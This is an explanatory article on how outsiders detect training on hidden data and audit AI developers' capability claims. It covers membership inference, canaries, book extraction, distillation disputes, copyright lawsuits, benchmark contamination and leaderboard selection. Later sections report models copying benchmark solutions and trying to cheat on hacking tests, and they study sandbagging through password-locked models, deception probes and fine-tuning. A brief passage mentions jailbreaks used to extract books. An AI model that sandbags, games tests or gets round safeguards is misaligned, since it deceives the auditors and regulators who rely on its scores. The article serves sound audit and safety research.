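The basic method is membership inference, which tests statistically whether a particular text was in a model's training data. An early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), applied it to classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone can reveal something private.

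### Testing a single text

The tester runs the text through the model and calculates a score. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which falls when the model trains on that text. If the loss is below some threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text.

This test would wrongly flag a standard legal disclaimer as training data, because a model can predict the text easily whether or not it trained on that copy. Testers therefore adjust the score. Some divide the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive writing. Some use the Min-K% method, which counts only the tokens that the model found least likely. Others subtract the loss of a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text. To calculate any of these scores, testers need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which many commercial products don't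 show.

To set the threshold, the tester also needs texts that the model certainly did not train on. Researchers use the AUC to measure how well a score separates the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Why the early results looked so good

The easiest way to find unseen texts is to take ones published after the model's training ended. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023, and Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on the Pythia models, whose creators had set aside some texts from the same sources and period as the training data. On Wikipedia articles, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

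Maini and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's older articles with other older articles that Pythia had not trained on. The AUC was still 0.7 even though neither group was now in the training data, so the test had been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

Debeshee Das and colleagues found the same flaw in several other benchmarks. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that simple programs using only the texts, and not the model, beat the best published tests.

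In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. They matched training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, until a program that saw only the words could do no better than chance at telling them apart. They then ran 18 membership tests on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, from the compression score, one of the simplest methods. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, which is enough to make a useless test look excellent.

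### The strongest tests so far

These poor results might mean that the tests are weak, or that training on a text leaves only a weak trace in the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running one of the strongest known tests at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half of the models had trained on any given text. The test checks whether the suspect model's loss on a text is more like the losses of the reference models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

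With 128 reference models per test and ordinary training, the best AUC was 0.699, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. The test worked better when models trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. But large developers commonly make only one pass over most of their data.

Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. The test also took far more computing power than any outsider could use to test a commercial model, because it requires training many models like the suspect one.

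Banaei and colleagues measured the trace a single document leaves in a model under more realistic conditions. They repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pre-training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

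Documents that were new to the model and inserted once became more predictable than their partners in 85% of pairs. Training on a document therefore leaves a trace, but how useful that trace is to a tester depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 at best | Not reported |
| Public checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
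| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

No real accuser would have the exact twin. Even with it, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Using a score that allowed for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. If half of the suspected documents were in the training data, about 79% of the first test's flags would be correct. If only one in 500 were, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

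Some documents are easier to detect. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange reached a detection rate of 52% when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. Papers inserted eight times reached 79%, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. After the developer's usual post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. These results come from one small model, and nobody has run the same experiment on a model the size of a commercial one.

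### Why an accuser can't state the false-alarm rate

A judge would want to know how often a test for hidden training data gives a positive result when the developer didn't use the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can determine this false positive rate for commercial models. The accuser would have to know how the same model would score the text if the developer had left it out of training, and finding out would require retraining the model many times on data that only the developer has.

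Accusers usually estimate their false-alarm rate on other texts that the model never saw. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate can be wrong. For example, a model that never trained on an article might, by chance, have a low loss on it in half of all possible training runs, but always have a high loss on the comparison texts. An accuser who treats low loss as evidence of training would then measure a false-alarm rate of zero, when the true rate for the article is 50%.

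Publishing a text also changes what other people write online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have written about Leo Osborne. A developer could remove every excerpt of the books from its training data, but its model would still learn about Harry Potter from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. The model would then assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, and the developer would wrongly appear to have trained on the books.

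Such effects can be large. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training a model on some scientific papers made other papers, which it had not trained on, more predictable. This effect was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. Membership tests often wrongly flag texts that closely resemble real training data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how an accused developer could exploit this by running the accuser's own test on such texts in front of the judge.

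Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply to laboratory studies, where researchers know what they left out of the training data. A cooperating developer could also train a comparison model for an auditor. Without that cooperation, a membership score for a single text justifies little more than further questions.

### Pooling weak evidence

Authors and publishers usually suspect that a developer used many of their texts, which is easier to detect than the use of a single text. Dataset inference tests the whole collection at once. In Maini and colleagues' version, the accuser supplies published texts and comparable texts they have never shared, such as unused drafts. A program calculates 52 membership scores for each text and uses half of the texts to learn which scores are informative for this kind of writing. It then combines the scores for each text in the other half and tests whether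 the published texts score differently, on average, from the unshared ones.

Averaging helps because random variation partly cancels out while a consistent difference remains. For matched pairs, the strength of the evidence is roughly

d × √n,

where d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, and n is the number of pairs. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, d was 0.71 with the exact twin, so 13 pairs give 2.6. A result above about 1.64 would occur by chance 5% of the time, and 13 pairs pass that mark in about 80% of attempts.

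Maini and colleagues tested their method on Pythia with 20 kinds of text, including scientific papers and Wikipedia. With 1,000 texts of each kind, it detected that all 20 had been used in training, and it raised no false alarms when the model had seen neither of the two groups of texts being compared. Their threshold allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm, which would be too loose for an accusation, but many of the results were far stronger, with p-values of 10^−30 or less.

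Those tiny probabilities assume that the two groups differ only in whether the model trained on them. The random split of Pythia's data guaranteed this, but an author's drafts would not, because a finished chapter is normally more polished than a discarded draft and other people may have quoted the chapter. Adding more texts does not fix the problem, because averaging removes random variation but not a systematic difference. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not trained on with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

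Another obstacle is that Maini and colleagues' method requires access to the model's loss, which they expect a trusted third party, such as a law-enforcement agency, to obtain from the developer. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that requires only the text a model generates, but this version fails if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

### Planting a random string

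Publishers can avoid the problem of finding a fair comparison by planting a canary, a unique random string, in a document before the developer collects it. The canary can be hidden in a web page's code, for example. The publisher draws it at random from a long list of strings and keeps the others unpublished. Later, a tester calculates the model's loss on every string in the list and ranks the strings by loss.

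If the developer did not use the page, the model has no connection with the draw, and the published string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact limit:

false-alarm rate ≤ k ÷ N,

where N is the number of strings on the list and k is the lowest place in the ranking that the publisher will accept as evidence. If one of 1,000 equally likely strings went online and the model ranks that string first, chance explains the result one time in 1,000. The publisher does not need to know anything about the developer's other data or how it trained the model.

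A single canary may leave too weak a trace to rank first. A publisher could plant 20, each drawn independently, and check whether all 20 rank in the top half of their lists. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. But the publisher has to choose the rule in advance. If it tests 1,000 canaries separately, each in a list of 1,000, and reports only the best result, there is a 63% chance that at least one ranks first by luck.

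The publisher must also be able to prove that it didn't pick the string after seeing the model's scores. It could do this by depositing a hash of the list and the draw with a third party before publication. The developer could remove many canaries with software that strips hidden or meaningless text from web pages. Canaries also don't work for material already published without them.

A watermark applies the same idea to ordinary prose. The writer's software uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, which a tester with the key can detect by counting the green words in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this succeeded when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The method suits text generated by a program, because human authors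 are unlikely to let software choose their words.

### Getting the text back out

The most direct evidence is a long passage of the text itself. If a model produces several paragraphs of a novel word for word, coincidence is not a serious explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as roughly

number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations.

Suppose a passage has 20 points at which the author could have chosen any of ten words equally well. There are then 10^20 plausible versions, so a tester who tried a million prompts would have a one in 100 trillion chance of getting the model to produce the original by luck. A match doesn't show that the model was trained on the text if the prompt has only one obvious continuation, as "1 2 3 4" does, or if the prompt contains the passage.

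In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how likely open models were to reproduce the next lines of a book exactly. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

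*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models with safeguards meant to prevent such extraction. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The researchers recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, but GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue.

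Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues studied the training texts that their test had identified most confidently in one model. They estimated that even the easiest to extract would take about 230,000 attempts to produce with 90% probability. Extraction therefore works mainly for famous or often-copied writing. Even then, the source may be uncertain, because a passage could have come from a pirated copy of the book or from the many websites that quote it.

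Products that search the web make detection harder, because a model may copy an article it looked up rather than one it was trained on. This issue arose in the Indian news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, ANI showed the court ChatGPT answers that it said closely copied its articles. OpenAI replied that most of the articles dated from August and September 2024, after the models' training data ended. The judge's preliminary view was that ChatGPT had looked the articles up online. ANI had also told the model to reproduce articles exactly, but could not show a verbatim copy. In July 2026 the court refused an interim injunction. An accuser should therefore test a model with web search turned off, using texts from before its training data ended.

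### Does one model descend from another?

A developer can also fine-tune someone else's published model and claim to have trained it from scratch. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues test for this in *Blackbox model provenance via palimpsestic membership inference* (2025), using the order of the original model's training data. Models retain recent training data best, so if a suspect model tends to predict text better the later it appeared in the original's training, it probably inherited the original's weights.

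This test, like a canary, can give an exact false-alarm rate because the original developer shuffled its data at random. An independently trained model would match that order only by chance, even if it had used the same texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match occurring by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

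The test works only if the original developer shuffled its data and recorded the order. It may also depend on how the original model was trained. Banaei and colleagues found that in their training run, early documents had left almost as strong a trace as late ones by the end. The model had forgotten more of the early documents, but it had also made larger updates when training on them, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

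### Copying a rival's answers

Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's outputs without copying its weights, so the rival's weights need not be derived from the original's. Unlike a novelist whose book may have been used for training, the company whose model was copied has logs of who queried it and what they asked.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alleged in February 2026 that others had covertly distilled their models without permission, according to Lawfare. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation against China in April.

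Anthropic alleged 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per fraudulent account. A busy programmer could generate that many, so a company that examined each account separately might notice nothing. It has to find signs that the accounts are connected.

On 8 September the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, published advice on detecting distillation, jointly with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies tell AI companies to look for unusual accounts, heavy use for the type of subscription, and query volumes that only a large business would normally generate. They also recommend sharing information with cloud companies and with the resellers that give customers access to many models, because a distiller can spread its requests among all of them. Some requests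 reach American companies through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a customer is.

The same advisory accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It said the Chinese government probably knew. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

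China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and accused the United States of double standards. It said distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

The ministry is right that distillation is standard. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and doing so is not itself illegal. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts, evasion of geographic restrictions and breaches of the terms of use. A company can admit to distillation in general and still deny all of these.

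Account logs can show that someone collected millions of answers, and perhaps who, but not that the answers went into a particular model's training data. A watermark could provide evidence that they did. If a company watermarked its answers to suspicious accounts and later found the same preference for green words in a rival's model, it could calculate how likely that was to happen by chance. The agencies suggest altering answers to suspected distillers for a different purpose, to make the answers less useful for training.

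### What lawsuits have revealed

A court can order a company to hand over records that outsiders otherwise lack. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, Anthropic's records showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections such as Library Genesis. They also showed that it had bought printed books in bulk and scanned them.

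No test of the finished model could have shown that the books were pirated, because pirated and purchased copies of a book contain the same words and would leave the same trace in the weights. Yet the ruling depended on how the books were obtained. Alsup held that training on them was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that this did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

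The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023, has not reached that stage. The public evidence is mostly what one side has selected from the other's documents. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* reports that the newspaper's brief quotes OpenAI researcher Nick Ryder telling the company's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall". Brockman replied, "ah nice." The exchange suggests that someone at OpenAI knew how to get articles meant for subscribers. On its own, it does not establish that anyone used the method to build a training dataset, and no court has ruled that anyone did.

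Lawyers disagree about how much the documents weaken OpenAI's fair use defence. One expert quoted in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* thought an internal message calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work probably destroys it. Others thought the documents were damaging but not decisive. The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training on such text "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026).

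On 23 October 2026 the New York Times and other news publishers filed a brief asking the court not to decide the case in OpenAI's and Microsoft's favour without a trial. PayAuthors, a site that grades copyright news by the reliability of its source, labels the brief an allegation in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers, who say the case covers 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

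Litigation can also make detection unnecessary. In the Delhi case, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on ANI's articles, so the court could consider whether the use was lawful without statistical evidence that it had happened. The judge provisionally accepted the training, on condition that the copies came from lawful sources, which excluded pirate libraries and paywalled sites accessed without permission. Under such a rule, internal messages about how a company obtained its data could matter more than any membership score.

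Court disclosure is slow, however. The Times sued in 2023, but the public saw the paywall messages only in 2026. Other material is still sealed or redacted at the companies' request. A claimant also needs some evidence before a court will order a company to disclose its files. A ranked canary or a long extracted passage could provide that evidence.

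## How can an auditor tell whether reported capabilities are true?

Hidden training data can also distort a developer's claims about its model's abilities. Developers usually support these claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data, inflates these scores because the model may reproduce answers from memory.

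### Has the model seen the questions?

Membership inference rarely works on a single text, but with a benchmark, an auditor can also test the order of the questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only if it memorised the file during training.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The auditor measures the probability that the model assigns to the whole file, then shuffles the questions and measures again, many times:

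p = (shuffles the model finds more likely than the published order + 1) ÷ (total shuffles + 1).

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1%, meaning an uncontaminated model would produce that result one time in 100. Reaching a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into about 50 blocks, compare the published order with the average shuffle inside each block, and combine the results.

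They tested the method by planting ten benchmarks in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. The method detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten or more times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. Missing single copies may not matter much, since earlier research they cite found that one copy barely raises a model's score.

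The test found little contamination in four public models. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. Across 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so Oren and colleagues treated the result as borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to models with 7 billion weights on multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one.

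If somebody sorted the questions by topic, a model may prefer the published order without having seen it, so an auditor who gets such a result has to rule out this innocent explanation. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, had this problem. Like most membership scores, the test needs token probabilities. It detects only copies of the file, so it misses reworded questions.

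With ordinary user access, an auditor can instead write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. If a model scores 85% on 1,000 old questions and 77% on 1,000 new ones, the new questions might simply be harder, so the auditor also tests a model whose training ended before the old benchmark came out. If that model's score falls from 60% to 57%, harder questions probably explain about three of the eight points. The other five suggest contamination, but the standard error on this comparison is nearly three points, so the auditor would want more questions before accusing the developer.

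### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, in August 2024. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. Developers cited the results in most major launches until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning it.

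One was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For the worst cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models under test reproduced the original programmer's repair, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, so old scores cannot be corrected for it.

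The other reason was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

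OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Searching the training data would not reveal this cheating, because it happened during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in hacking tests, where all five frontier models it examined tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An auditor therefore has to check how a model completed the tasks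 as well as how many it passed.

Keeping questions private prevents most contamination, and OpenAI now favours unpublished tasks that experts write for testing. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. Faults like those in SWE-bench Pro could remain for years in a benchmark that no outsider can read. Also, once an auditor sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so they are no longer private. An auditor can reduce both problems by publishing a hash of the questions beforehand, using them once and releasing them afterwards.

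### The best of 27

A developer can inflate a score without changing the training data, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known dispute over this practice involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula also used in sports rankings converts the votes into scores. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

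*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. LMArena publishes scores only for models that the developer makes available, so the other results stayed hidden. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on LMArena's leaderboard.

Every score contains some random error because it rests on a limited number of votes. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be

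true score + 2.0 × standard error.

The multiplier grows slowly, from about 1.9 for 20 versions to 2.25 for 50. To measure the error, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 22 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that many votes, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points by luck. That gain would raise the model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it could still change the ranking, since four other models sat between the two identical copies.

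LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5, so much of the difference comes from how many votes each side assumed. LMArena also objected that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. The simulation is weak evidence because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

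If half of a model's votes arrive after the developer has chosen its best-scoring version, only about half of the gain from luck remains. LMArena promised that when more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also argued that choosing the best version gives users a better model, but users benefit only if the developer releases that version.

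Meta's announcement of Llama 4, which Willison reproduced, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The version people could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the tested version to please human voters, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the tested version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd on LMArena. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses an index of general capability instead of votes, places Maverick 15th of 101 models at release.

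Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard had not specifically banned customised models, and the tested version had "Experimental" in its name. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on benchmarks. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was criticising the company as he left, but his statement is still an admission by a senior insider. It is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a developer can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

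An auditor can catch this kind of substitution by testing the released model. Finding out how many other versions the developer tried is harder and requires records from the leaderboard or the developer. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. For tests inside a company, an auditor could require the developer to register each attempt in advance, as Liu and Sharma do for training runs.

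### Why a score may be too low

When high capability triggers legal duties or a company's own safeguards, the auditor has to worry that scores are too low rather than too high. Scores can be too low by accident because of weak elicitation, where the tester gives the model poor instructions, too few attempts or no tools. A developer can also lower the score deliberately, by testing badly or by training the model to fail certain tasks.

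A model can also sandbag, or strategically underperform, without anyone at the company intending it, for example because it detects a test and has learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to. There is little evidence that they do so unprompted in real tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that a search of the institute's past test runs found no overt signs of sandbagging, though some models detected that they were being tested or avoided a task without openly refusing.

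An auditor can correct the figure without knowing which of these causes produced it. The first step is to run the tests independently, on a version without the product's safeguards, and with as much effort as a determined user would make. The software through which a model works on a test can also alter its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to that software for its benchmark in February 2026.

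Fine-tuning a model on a few correct examples may bring out an ability it has but does not display, whereas teaching it a missing skill usually takes much more training. Developers also use reinforcement learning to draw out dangerous capabilities before a release, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that specially trained test models could resist this training.

An auditor with no access can still do a simple check by comparing reported capabilities with past trends. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If a developer's previous model could complete tasks that take a person an hour, that trend would predict four-hour tasks 16 months later, and the developer would need to explain a report of no progress. It may have a good reason, such as having built a smaller, cheaper model. Kaplan's figures on pre-training loss also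 showed how poorly one measure of a model can predict another.

Once the model is on sale, an auditor can also compare its reported capabilities with its performance in use. A single confirmed success refutes a claim that the model cannot do something. To check a reported success rate of 10%, the auditor also needs a record of failures, which users seldom post online. As with Volkswagen's cars, a gap between performance in tests and in use shows that the test result misled people but not why. This check also comes after the model has been released without the safeguards that a higher score would have required.

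### Catching the act of sandbagging

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to examine people suspected of faking memory loss. If each question has four options, someone who knows nothing scores about 25%. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. On 200 questions, guessing produces 35 or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct one, so their scores did not fall below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this preference as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, but notes that a more capable model might not show it.

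Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to two ordinary Llama models that had not been trained to sandbag. The larger model gave incriminating answers to three questions and the smaller one to six.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test so far, which AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other three performed at full ability, though two of them had odd but harmless behaviours meant to attract suspicion. A blue team, which did not know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to examine them without training them, then another 80 hours with training allowed. The table gives the blue team's confidence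 that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did its best | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, wrongly accused all three honest models, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. In the second phase it again caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused two of the three honest models. The team therefore classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate a general detection rate, and the rules may have led the team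 to overstate its confidence.

Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the blue team most. Cedar's mistakes looked natural, while honest models sometimes improved with prompts that should have made no difference. Relying on trends can also mislead auditors. The red team had padded Yew, a small model, with layers that did nothing, and the blue team became suspicious because it looked much larger than its performance suggested.

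The team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the harmless habits also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), notes that probes' performance varies from model to model and that they generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

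Fine-tuning worked much better. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to one task, then tested it on the rest of the benchmark. This brought out Cedar's full ability, which is how the team caught it. The same method would probably have caught Oak by raising its score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. The training example would have had to be a hacking task, because Oak held back only on those.

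However, the same training also raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by ten points, although Baobab was not hiding any capabilities. The size of the gain also does not show how much a model withheld. Oak's password raised Oak's score by only 13 points.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning mainly as a way to remove sandbagging. A regulator could apply its threshold to the score after fine-tuning and leave the question of deceit for later. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is the safer one to use, even if an honest developer objects that the training added ability as well as revealing it, because a customer who can fine-tune the model could reach that score too. A single example is less certain to be enough for a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to, since Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually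 easy to unlock.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) tests detectors on models whose hidden ability the researchers have confirmed. The tests use the white-box access that a developer has to its own models.

### Is the tested model the one customers get?

A developer can hide a model's capabilities by submitting a weaker model for testing, without having to train the original to underperform. It can also pass a test with an expensive model and then serve customers a cheaper version. An auditor who holds both sets of weights can compare their hashes, but auditors usually have only the models' answers.

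*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares those answers statistically. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the tested model and to the public service, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Similarity can be measured as the share of character positions at which two answers match. The auditor then calculates

D = S₁ + S₂ − 2 × S₁₂,

where S₁ is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the tested model, S₂ is the same for the public service, and S₁₂ is the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. If S₁ is 0.40, S₂ is 0.42 and S₁₂ is 0.41, D is zero and the two look the same. If S₁₂ is only 0.35, D is 0.12. To find out whether chance could explain that, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often D comes out as large.

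The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models, using an average of ten answers per prompt. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, 11 produced different outputs from the weights Meta had published.

The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold. At a rate of 5%, a daily check of an honest service would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

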